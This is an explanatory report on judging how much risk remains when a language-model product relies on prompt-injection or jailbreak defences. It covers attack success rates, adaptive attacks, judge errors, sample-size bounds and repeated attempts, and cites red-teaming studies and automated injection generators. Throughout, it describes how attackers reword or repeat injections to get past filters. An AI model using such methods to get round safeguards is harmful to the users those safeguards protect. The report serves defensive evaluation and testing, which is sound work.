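# Estimating the residual risk of AI security controls that have not been tested against adaptive attackers

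## What a test on known attacks can and cannot show

Companies that build products on large language models (AI systems that read and write text, and increasingly operate other software) usually protect them with security controls. A control, or safeguard, is any measure meant to make an attack fail or do less harm, such as a filter on what the model reads, a classifier on what it writes, extra training that hardens the model, or a limit on what it has permission to do. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a control needs to estimate the risk that remains with it in place. Often the evidence is a test on a fixed attack set, meaning attacks collected or generated without reference to the control. Real attackers have no reason to limit themselves to that set. An adaptive attacker studies the control's design, or just observes its behavior, and changes the attack accordingly. This makes it hard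 to judge how useful the fixed test is for estimating the remaining risk.

In an invented example, an assistant reads a company's incoming email, drafts replies and can forward files. The assistant's vendor offers a filter that scans each message first and withholds any it flags as an attack. To test the filter, the vendor takes 400 attack emails that predate it and sends each one once with the filter off and once with it on.

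| | Out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed without the filter | 160 | 40% |
| Attacks that succeed with the filter | 4 | 1% |
| Attacks that the filter flags | 380 | 95% |

The vendor reports a 97.5% reduction in successful attacks, from 160 to 4. The arithmetic is correct, but a buyer would be mistaken to read 97.5% as the share of the danger that the filter removes.

The emails in the example are prompt injections: instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads, meant to make it act against its user. Email suits this purpose well. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), explains that current assistants generally take the developer's trusted instructions and outside material in one combined input, so an attacker can pass off commands as ordinary data. In a jailbreak, the user is the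 attacker and tries to get the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas injections target particular users, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), treats risk as a function of the likelihood of a harmful event and the severity of its impact, so none of the figures in the table is itself a risk. Residual risk is the risk that remains once security measures are in place. Inherent risk is the level without them. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the risk to an organisation when management has taken no direct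 or focused action to alter the risk's severity. It also distinguishes an organisation's actual residual risk, which is the only kind a vendor's test bears on, from the target residual risk that the organisation would prefer.

NIST splits likelihood into the chance that somebody launches an attack and the chance that the attack, once launched, does harm. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts judged successful under stated test conditions, informs only the second. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. Two firms can run the same filter, with the same 1% ASR, and have very different residual risks because one receives two hostile emails a year and the other receives two thousand. Their risks can also differ because one firm's assistant only writes summaries while the other's can send money.

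### Fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues note that the stock prompts in public attack collections were effective against some earlier language model when they first came out. Running them against a new filter is therefore mostly a test of transferred attacks, which are built against one system and then used on another. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends testing with transferred attacks, but ones built against a substitute model as similar to the defended one as the tester can find. A tester who reuses a collection does not choose the model its attacks were built against.

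*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defenders have completely specified the defence. The attacker exploits knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. If the vendor then changes the filter, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and somebody has to build one against the new version.

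Researchers came to insist on adaptive testing through work on image classifiers, where a typical attack is a small change to a picture that makes the software mislabel it. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, presented a library of reference attacks and wrote that if a defence scored well against one of them, "the test conclusively shows that the defense is strong". Two years later both co-authored a paper with Carlini and colleagues that takes nearly the opposite view. It says that existing attacks with default settings, even state-of-the-art ones, are not enough because their makers adapted them only to existing defences, and it describes an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility". The older habit has returned in work on language models. Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past 12 recent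 defences, complain that reusing a fixed set of prompts is now common practice.

A fixed test seems to have "very limited utility" for supporting claims of robustness. Someone estimating risk can learn a little more from it, but has to be careful about which quantity it estimates.

### The direction of the bound

Start with a threat model: an outsider wants the assistant to forward a confidential file, can send one email, and knows how the filter works. A great many possible emails fit that description. Each has some chance of success, and the worst-case ASR is the chance of the best one. Nobody can try them all. But the attacks that a tester did try are among them, so the worst case cannot be lower than the best attack tried. And the best attack in a set cannot do worse than the set's average:

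worst-case ASR ≥ ASR of the best attack tried ≥ average ASR of the attacks tried

The vendor's 1% is an estimate of the figure on the far right, subject to sampling error. Both inequalities point the same way, and the test provides none in the other direction. As Goodfellow and Papernot explain, testing that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist, while a security guarantee would need reasonable confidence that at most n do.

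The best attack in a test set can succeed far more often than the average one. Four of the vendor's 400 emails got past the filter and worked. The vendor sent each email once, so nobody knows how reliably those four would work again. If each works nine times in ten and the other 396 never work, the best known attack has an ASR of 90%, while the average over the set is 0.9%. An average also doesn't show what an attacker gains by matching the attack to the task. Suppose two attacks are tried on the same ten tasks, and one succeeds on five and the other on the remaining five. Each scores 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each task succeeds on all ten. For this reason, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks, keeping the best result for each input, and averaging those results.

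The same inequality implies that the filter's worst-case protection, meaning the share of attacks that fail, is at most about 99%, and it may be far less. The vendor's 97.5% compares two lower limits on the attack success rate, 1% with the filter and 40% without it, so the worst-case reduction could be higher or lower. An adaptive attacker would presumably beat 40% against the bare assistant as well. The test results are compatible with a worst case of 95% in both conditions, which would mean the filter achieves no reduction. They are also compatible with a worst case of 100% without the filter and 1% with it, which would be a 99% reduction.

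All this holds only if the tested attacks fall within the threat model. If some of the 400 emails had come from a colleague's account, their success would not set a lower limit on what an outsider without access to such an account could achieve. The goal, budget and judge used in the test must also match those in the threat model.

The attacks may also have failed because they were poor. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing for this by running the original evaluation on a version of the defence that has been deliberately made vulnerable. If the evaluation finds no successful attack there, it should not be trusted. The vendor's run without the filter is roughly similar to this check. It shows that 160 emails in the collection can hijack the assistant, but not that any of them were suited to getting past this filter. Even an evaluation that passes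 the check gives only a lower limit, though a more informative one.

### Reused attacks and the worst case

The 1% is also an estimate, which could be too high or too low, of how often attacks will succeed if attackers send emails from the same collection, unchanged and in roughly the same mix. If a thousand such emails arrive, about ten should work. Some attackers surely do this, and for them the fixed test is decent evidence.

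This reuse rate can be far below the worst case, as two imaginary filters show. Filter A has learned a general difference between injected instructions and normal mail, and catches nearly all injected instructions however the attacker words them. Filter B holds a list of 380 known attack emails and flags only exact matches. On the vendor's 400 emails, each filter flags 380 and lets 4 attacks succeed, so the two are equally good against reused attacks. But an attacker who rewrites one sentence of a known email gets past Filter B and faces the unprotected assistant, on which even the old attacks succeeded 40% of the time. Real products presumably fall somewhere between the two, and a buyer cannot work out where from the vendor's table.

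Even the 1% reuse rate applies only to attackers who do not learn from their results. An attacker who notices which four emails get through and then sends only those has adapted without writing anything new, so the 1% rate no longer applies.

CAISI ran both sorts of test on an assistant built on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers (people who attack a system in order to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on some of the test tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The static-to-adaptive gap, which is the ASR under adaptive attack minus the ASR on a fixed attack set, was therefore 70 percentage points. The 11% figure was accurate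 for attackers who use only existing attacks, but it was a very loose lower limit for attackers who develop new ones. The 81% figure is also a lower limit, because a longer exercise might have found a stronger attack.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker sends

Testers must choose how much to assume the attacker knows, a question cryptographers settled long ago. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. Under the second, a system must not require secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Security engineers now use Kerckhoffs's principle to mean assuming that the attacker knows the design and relying on a key for security.

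Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to assume that defenders can keep the defence algorithm secret, but they allow a small secret that defenders can easily replace and that nobody can extract by querying the system. In the email example, a new random marker that the software generates for each message might qualify, but the filter's flagging threshold probably would not, because anyone who can buy the product can send it messages and see which ones get through.

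Many attackers will know little about the filter, so an estimate for a particular group of attackers may reasonably assume less knowledge, provided it states the assumption. If it assumes that attackers do not adjust to the control at all, it has a non-adaptive threat model, and its result applies only to such attackers. Limited knowledge may also hinder attackers less than defenders hope. The attacks that CAISI's team developed in a simulated workplace also succeeded in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings. This supports the point only in part, because the settings were unfamiliar but the model was not. NIST expects highly capable, well-resourced and purposeful attackers to defeat commonly available protections.

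The vendor's test relies on a common assumption in machine learning, that test and use draw on the same distribution (the same pool of cases, in the same proportions). An engineer who scores X-ray software on randomly drawn examples, for instance, expects about the same score in the clinic, where patients do not choose their X-rays to fool the software. An attacker, however, chooses an input after the defence exists, because the defence fails on it. Even the formal guarantees of statistical learning theory typically cover only inputs from the distribution on which the model trained, as Goodfellow and Papernot point out. Testing 40,000 emails from the vendor's pool instead of 400 would therefore estimate the average more precisely but might still reveal very little about the worst case.

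Random testing is bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure, but an attacker can search for it deliberately.

To turn the vendor's table into a usable estimate, the assessor first establishes what the 1% measured, then allows for sample size, duplicate attacks and repeated attempts, and works out what the 95% detection rate means in use. The assessor next considers the evidence on how much such rates have changed when attackers adapted, how much protection several controls give together, and which limits hold whatever the attacker sends. The assessor needs all of this to calculate a range for the residual risk, state it and keep it current, and decide how much credit an untested control deserves.

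## Establishing what the reported attack success rate measured

Before using the vendor's 1%, an assessor has to know what the vendor counted as a success, what each email tried to make the assistant do, and under what conditions the vendor sent it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of something beyond the cases observed, as a medical statistician treats the survival rate in a drug trial.

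An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds, which depends on three choices. The success criteria define which system behavior counts as a success. The distribution of attacker goals describes what attackers want and how often they want each thing. The conditions specify what attackers know, what they can change and how often they may try. Testers usually have to approximate the criteria with a judge and the goals with a list of attacks. For the outsider who wants a confidential file, the natural criterion is that the file reaches an outside address. If the vendor's judge instead counted any reply that followed an injected instruction, the 1% does not measure how often the file gets out.

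Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would fail this condition however many patients it enrolled. Measurement validity requires that each ASR accurately measure its underlying probability. The vendor's 97.5% compares two ASRs, so both conditions apply to it. It probably meets the first, since the vendor sent the same emails once each in both runs.

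### One try or many

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat reported an attack success rate of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the testers had judged one response to each harmful request for the method that scored 0.31. For the other method, they had generated 392 responses to each request and judged only the most promising one. A request that works one time in a hundred has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison cannot show which method is better.

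Chouldechova and colleagues then drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of about 50 model configurations. These varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words, among other settings. The one-try ASR stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature. As temperature increased, many requests succeeded less often, while others that had practically never succeeded began to do so occasionally, so the average hardly changed.

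A one-try average is a poor guide to how often repeated tries succeed. In one invented set of ten requests, two always work and eight never do, so the ASR is 20% after one try and still 20% after 49. In a second invented set of ten, each request has a 20% chance of working on each try, so the ASR is also 20% after one try but practically 100% after 49. The vendor sent each email only once, so its 1% could reflect either pattern.

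Repeating a plain request many times can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. An earlier study had reported a one-try ASR of 31% for 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of those requests 50 times at a high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, although with a different judge.

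A jailbreak ASR usually measures the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Suppose the vendor's 400 emails pursued 40 goals, with ten emails for each, and the four successful emails each achieved a different goal. The vendor could truthfully report a success rate of either 1% of attempts or 10% of goals. The right rate to use depends on the attacker whose success the assessor wants to estimate.

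| What the tester counts | Attacker for whom the count is suitable |
|---|---|
| Success on a single try | Someone who can send one email |
| At least one success in a stated number of tries | Someone who can keep sending the same email |
| At least one success among several different attacks on a goal | Someone who can try a range of attacks |
| The success rate of the best single attack across all goals | Someone who reuses one template for everything |

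The assessor should also ask whether the tester used the same goals to choose the best single attack and to score it. If so, some of its success may be luck, and it will tend to succeed less often on new goals.

### What the attacks were after

Some collections of harmful requests include harmless ones. The 160 requests above were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI providers, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that one request clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had reported its highest ASR, over 0.80, for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Much of that figure may reflect models answering acceptable questions.

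A set of attack emails can have the same fault. If an email makes the assistant end its reply with a joke, the injection worked, but the buyer learns little about whether an injection could extract a file. If only 50 of the vendor's 400 emails were designed to get a file forwarded, only those 50 directly test whether the outsider could achieve that goal.

Attacks that fail even without the filter, by contrast, make the reported ASR misleadingly low. Of the vendor's 400 emails, 240 failed against the assistant with no filter. Adding another 400 such emails would cut the reported ASR from 1% to 0.5% without any change to the filter. Assuming that the 4 successes came from the 160 emails that worked without the filter, the ASR for those emails with the filter is 2.5%.

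### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss a real success, and it can score a failure as a success. Let h be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of failed attempts that it scores as successes. For one try per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

expected reported ASR = h × true ASR + f × (1 − true ASR)

Equally safe systems can have different reported attack success rates (ASRs) if the judge makes different kinds of errors on them. In one example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported ASR averages 60% on the system where most of the judge's errors are false alarms, and 46% on the one where most are missed successful attacks.

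Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

true ASR = (reported ASR − f) / (h − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which statisticians have known since 1978, to language-model judges. It estimates h and f from a human-labelled sample and adds a confidence interval that allows for error in both that sample and the test.

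Suppose a tester scores 400 responses from a hardened model, with no filter in front of it, and the judge finds 4 successes. The true ASR on those attacks could be quite different from 1%:

| Successes recognised (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | True ASR implied by a reported 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 0% | 2% |
| 17% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% |

When the ASR is low, nearly every attempt fails, and the judge could wrongly count any of these failures as a success. Two such false alarms in 400 attempts would account for half of the reported successes. The low reported ASR also limits how high the false-alarm rate f could have been. If f were 5%, the judge would report an ASR of about 5% on average even if no attack worked. A reported 1% therefore suggests that f was no more than about 1% in that test, which leaves misses as the larger concern.

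Automated judges can miss most successful attacks. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task recognised 97% of the harmful responses. Three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, recognised 65%, 17% and 6%. Gao did not tune their prompts, so better prompts might have helped, and judging whether an email assistant has been hijacked is a different task. Still, it isn't safe to assume that an unchecked judge finds most successful attacks.

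Gao recommends publishing the judge's recall (the h above) and its precision (the share of its reported successes that are real), both measured on human-labelled responses from the same test. Using the same test matters because precision depends on how common real successes are. The trained classifier had a precision of 0.835 on one set of responses. Gao's figures imply that about 45% of those responses were harmful and that the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 16%. At the same false-alarm rate, precision would drop to about 6% if only 1% of responses were harmful.

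According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply when the judge barely separates successes from failures. In the formula, h − f is then close to zero.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on the results of jailbreak attempts and found the judges only slightly better than chance. The labels covered only responses that another automated judge had already scored as harmful, so the sample was probably harder to judge than an ordinary one, and it cannot show how many successes judges miss. It does show that false alarms build up when the attacker tries many times. One attack, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request, appeared to be the most successful against a small model, but it had the lowest attack success rate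 of those compared after correction for the judge's precision.

Judges sometimes disagree because nobody has defined what counts as a successful attack. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave four judges the same stored responses and got ASRs that differed by a factor of two to four, largely because the judges treated partly completed answers differently. All four agreed on the direction of the effect under study, but judges can disagree on direction too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge reversed the ranking, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

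The problem is smaller in the email example because the filter withheld 380 messages, so the judge could only be wrong about the other 20. Even if all 20 had succeeded, the ASR on this collection would have been 5%. A person can read 20 transcripts in an afternoon, and the buyer should ask for this check. The run without the filter also needs checking, because false alarms there inflate the baseline. If the judge had a 10% false-alarm rate and no misses, about 27 of the 160 recorded successes would be false.

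A judge that is a language model may also refuse to score a response, and the tester has to decide how to count the refusal. Suppose the judge had refused to score 8 of the 20 emails. Counting refusals as failed attacks keeps the ASR at 1%. When one response went unscored, Zhang and colleagues dropped that prompt from both sides of the comparison. Doing the same here would give 4 out of 392, still about 1%. But a judge may well refuse the most harmful responses more often than the rest, so both methods could understate the ASR. It is better to have a person score the 8 emails. If that isn't possible, the tester should report a range from 1% to 3%, where the upper end counts all 8 as successes.

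### What the filter changed

The filter flagged 380 attacks, but the number of successes fell by only 156. The difference consists of attacks that would have failed anyway. If the assistant would have treated each email the same way in both runs, the results divide as follows:

| | Succeeds without the filter | Fails without the filter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 156 | 224 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 16 | 20 |
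| Total | 160 | 240 | 400 |

So 59% of the flags fell on emails that the assistant would have resisted by itself. A filter that flagged only the 240 failed attacks would have a detection rate of 60% but would prevent no successful attacks. The vendor's filter could have flagged the same 380 emails and let through 20 successful attacks, if every email it missed had been dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues measured how many harmful prompts were blocked by a guard, a classifier that blocks suspicious inputs, and how many the model itself refused. They put one text-only guard in front of two openly available models and tested it in three settings. They sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition and compared the results with undefended runs. When the guard blocks an input, a fixed message replaces the model's answer, so a tester can count the guard's blocks separately from the model's refusals.

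| What the guard received | Blocks by the guard | Refusals by the model | Guard's share of refusals | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing harmful, because the attack used a channel the guard does not read | 0 | 36–91 | 0% | 1 point |
| The disguised attack, as sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 9–20 points |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 38–59 points |

In the middle row, the guard blocked nearly 30% of attacks but prevented a smaller share from succeeding, because the model would have resisted some of the blocked attacks anyway. The smallest of the row's four drops in attack success was not statistically significant, and a repeat of the experiment gave drops of 14 to 28 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that the share of refusals does not measure harm prevented. It shows which component refused. Comparing the results with an undefended run shows the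 guard's effect.

The last row describes a test that no real defender could reproduce, because an attacker does not supply a plain copy of a disguised request. Testers can create this situation by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that some published test software doesn't distinguish the text an attacker sends from the original request in the benchmark. The only inflated result they could identify came from their own tests, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere. A buyer should ask the vendor exactly what text the filter received.

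### Relative reduction, absolute reduction and the baseline

The vendor's 97.5% is a relative reduction, and the absolute reduction is 39 percentage points. A relative reduction can be large even when few attacks would have succeeded without the guard. When Zhang and colleagues sent undisguised requests, the same guard blocked all 100 on both models. The ASR fell from 45% to zero on one model and from 5% to zero on the other. The relative reduction was 100% both times, but the guard prevented nine times as many successful attacks on the first model.

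A buyer also cannot assume that a relative reduction measured on one system will hold on another. A second guard blocked 81 of the 100 requests on each model. On the weaker model, the ASR fell from 45% to 9%, a reduction of 80%. On the stronger model, it was 5% with and without the guard. That result is imprecise because it rests on only five successes, but a buyer could not have inferred the difference from the block counts, which were identical.

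A weak baseline makes any control look more effective. Suppose the email assistant has its own protection, such as asking the user before it forwards a file, and the vendor switched this off only for the run without the filter. With it on in both runs, suppose 16 emails succeed without the filter and 4 with it. The filter's relative reduction is then 75% and its absolute reduction 3 points. Most of the advertised 97.5% reduction would be due to the confirmation step rather than the filter. The figure would also be inflated if the vendor took the baseline from an older, weaker assistant than the one the buyer uses.

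The ASR with the filter on is 1% in every version of this comparison. An estimate of residual risk should start from that rate, measured on the buyer's own configuration. The reduction in ASR helps the buyer decide whether the filter is worth buying.

### What a test report must contain

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define attack success rate ambiguously, and that outsiders can seldom resolve the ambiguity without detailed logs. A buyer should therefore ask for logs of individual attempts as well as the facts below.

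| Fact | What the email vendor has supplied |
|---|---|
| Success criterion, in words | Nothing |
| Source, age and goals of the attacks | 400 emails older than the filter; no list of goals |
| What the attackers knew and could change | Nothing about this filter; no changes to the emails |
| Tries per attack, number of goals and counting rule | One try per email; number of goals missing |
| Who or what judged success, with error rates on a human-checked sample from the same test | Nothing |
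| Number of unscored attempts and how the tester counted them | Nothing |
| Exact input that the control received | Nothing beyond the statement that it scans each message |
| Versions and settings of the control and the assistant | Nothing |
| Baseline, including which other protections were on | Filter off; other protections unknown |
| Successes and failures with and without the control, split by whether it flagged the attack | Totals of 160, 4 and 380, without the split |
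| Share of harmless messages that the control blocks | Nothing |

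## Allowing for sample size, duplicate attacks and repeated attempts

Even if the judge made no mistakes and attackers only sent emails like those in the vendor's collection, the 1% would still be uncertain. The vendor tried 400 emails out of a larger pool of possible ones, and a different 400 would probably have produced a different count.

### The interval around 4 in 400

If the vendor drew the emails at random from the pool and tried each one once, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 400 tosses of a heavily biased coin. This holds even if some emails are more likely to succeed than others, because p is the average chance of success across the pool.

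The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval contains the values of the true rate p that fit the observed count reasonably well. For 4 successes in 400 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If p were at the lower end, 4 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if p were at the upper end, 4 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Over many samples, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

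The usual shortcut, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives roughly 0% to 2.0% here. It works badly when there are few successes, and in this case it understates the upper limit, which matters more for risk than the lower limit. With ten times as many emails and the same 1% rate (40 in 4,000), the exact interval would shrink to between 0.7% and 1.4%.

### When no attack succeeds

An observed rate of zero has an upper limit too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. (This is a one-sided 95% limit. The upper end of a two-sided exact 95% interval is about 3.7/n.) Zero successes in 400 emails would give an upper limit of 0.75%. But if only 50 of those emails were attempts to get a file forwarded, the limit for file theft would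 be 6%.

Anthropic reported a zero of this kind in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026), the test report published with the model. The test consisted of 10 attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios containing injections by professional red teamers. None succeeded when Anthropic turned on auto mode, which checks incoming content for injections and blocks actions that look dangerous. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% for the share of such scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would work. This limit applies to Opus 5 with auto mode on, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

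Dividing 3 by the 1,290 attempts, which gives 0.23%, would be wrong because attempts in the same scenario evidently tend to succeed or fail together. Ten attempts in one scenario therefore carry much less information than ten separate scenarios would. Without safeguards, about 48 attempts (3.70%) succeeded, all in just 11 scenarios. If each attempt had had an independent 3.70% chance of success, about 40 scenarios would have had at least one success.

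The sample is also too small to rank similar models. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, failed in one of the 129 scenarios with auto mode on. The exact confidence interval for 1 in 129 reaches about 4.2%, so the difference between one failure and none could easily be due to chance.

### Variants of one technique

Collections of attacks have the same problem. Suppose the vendor's 400 emails consist of 20 techniques, each in 20 wordings. The filter will probably catch most wordings of a technique it recognises and may miss most wordings of one it doesn't, so testing more than a few wordings of each technique adds little information about the filter.

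Survey statisticians face this when they question several members of one household, whose answers tend to agree. They divide the sample size by a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of variants per technique, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two variants of the same technique. It is 0 if variants succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always do the same thing. With 20 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 400 emails carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. Repeating the exact calculation with the smaller sample and the same 1% rate gives an approximate upper limit:

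| Correlation between variants | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent emails | Upper limit when 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 400 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 138 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 38 | 11% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19% |

A correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but not an extreme one. The Opus 5 browser results without safeguards imply a correlation of at least roughly 0.35 between attempts in the same scenario. Grouping attempts by scenario is different from the grouping assumed here, so this figure only indicates what is plausible.

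The buyer can get a better estimate from the vendor's logs if someone labels each email by technique. If the four successful emails used four different techniques, the successes show no sign of clustering. If all four were variants of one technique, they imply a correlation of about 0.16 and a design effect of about 4. Four successes are too few to estimate a correlation well, so the buyer should also check how the 20 emails that the filter missed are distributed among the techniques.

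### More successful attacks, weaker defence

Developers often train a model on attacks that have succeeded against it, and sometimes cite the number of attacks as evidence of thoroughness. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a larger collection produces a better defence. It used two automated red-teaming tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which train a language model by trial and reward to write injections. Each tool attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 successful injections covering 69% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer found 4,282 covering 33%.

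The researchers then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three attacks that neither had been trained on. Under the strongest attack, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 tasks (47.5%), while the copy trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11 (27.5%). Training on the larger collection also produced the weaker defence in two of three further comparisons, which used a different model or training method.

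This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the exact intervals overlap (about 32% to 64% for 19 in 40, and 15% to 44% for 11 in 40). In the other three comparisons, the two copies differed by only one or two tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them when the model was unprotected. So the failure rates are higher than they would be on ordinary tasks.

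He and colleagues think the tools mostly reworded a few techniques. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by wording, which an attack generator can change without changing the technique. To measure variety in technique, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An algorithm then found a small set of components from which it could approximately rebuild all the descriptions. Finally, a language model rated from 0 to 1 how completely those components explained injections from outside the collection.

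If a tool keeps finding new techniques, this score should rise as its collection grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two of nine rounds. The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, adds a bonus to the reward for each successful attack, equal to 1 minus the attack's score against the components already found, so a reworded old attack earns almost no bonus. The score for PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60. But nobody has checked the language model's ratings against human judgment.

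Models hardened with PIPETTE failed on at most 4 of the 40 tasks (10%) against attackers who had about 250 tries per task. The exact interval for 4 in 40 is about 3% to 24%. PIPETTE uses a different training procedure, so its broader collection of attacks may explain only part of the result. There is some independent support for the idea that breadth helps. *AutoPI* (2026) cites an experiment in which developers added generated attacks built on just two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

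### Repeated attempts

The vendor's 1% is a rate per email, but an attacker who wants a confidential file can send more than one. What matters for residual risk is the success rate of an attack campaign, meaning everything one attacker does in pursuit of one goal. If every try has an independent chance p of working, the chance that at least one of k tries works is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed 39.5% of the time. But if the system always fails in 1% of scenarios and never in the rest, 50 attempts at a randomly chosen scenario still have only a 1% chance of success. Most real systems have some scenarios that are easier to attack than others, which puts a 50-attempt campaign's chance of success between 1% and 39.5%. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed 39.5%.

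In the email example, the chance of success over 50 tries depends on what the attacker repeats. A filter will normally give the same email the same score each time, so the 380 flagged emails would stay blocked however often someone sent them. The four that worked would probably work again at least once in 50 tries. The other 16 got past the filter but failed against the assistant, whose responses vary, so some of them might work on a later try. An attacker who picks one email from the collection and sends it 50 times would therefore have about a 1% to 5% chance of succeeding at least once.

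Sending 50 different emails from the collection is much more effective, with a success rate of about 40%. The formula also increases sampling error, so the exact interval of 0.3% to 2.5% per email becomes about 13% to 72% for a campaign of 50 independent tries.

Published results show where actual systems fall between the two extremes. Anthropic's system card gives results for one try and for 15 tries on 1,130 attacks from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for an older model on an earlier Gray Swan test, and VentureBeat gives rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards. The last column below applies the formula for independent tries to the one-try rate.

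| Model | One try | Number of tries | Reported success rate | Rate if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |

The formula for independent tries overestimates the success rate in every row, though the first row is close enough that rounding of the 0.2% matters. Assuming that repetition makes no difference would be a worse mistake, since the reported rates are between 4 and 13 times the one-try rates. The two rows for Opus 4.5 show the usual pattern. The first ten tries work almost as well as independent ones, because they quickly break the easier cases, and later tries meet mostly hard cases. CAISI likewise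 found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% to 80%. (The table isn't a fair ranking of companies. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while OpenAI's public service may have included some.)

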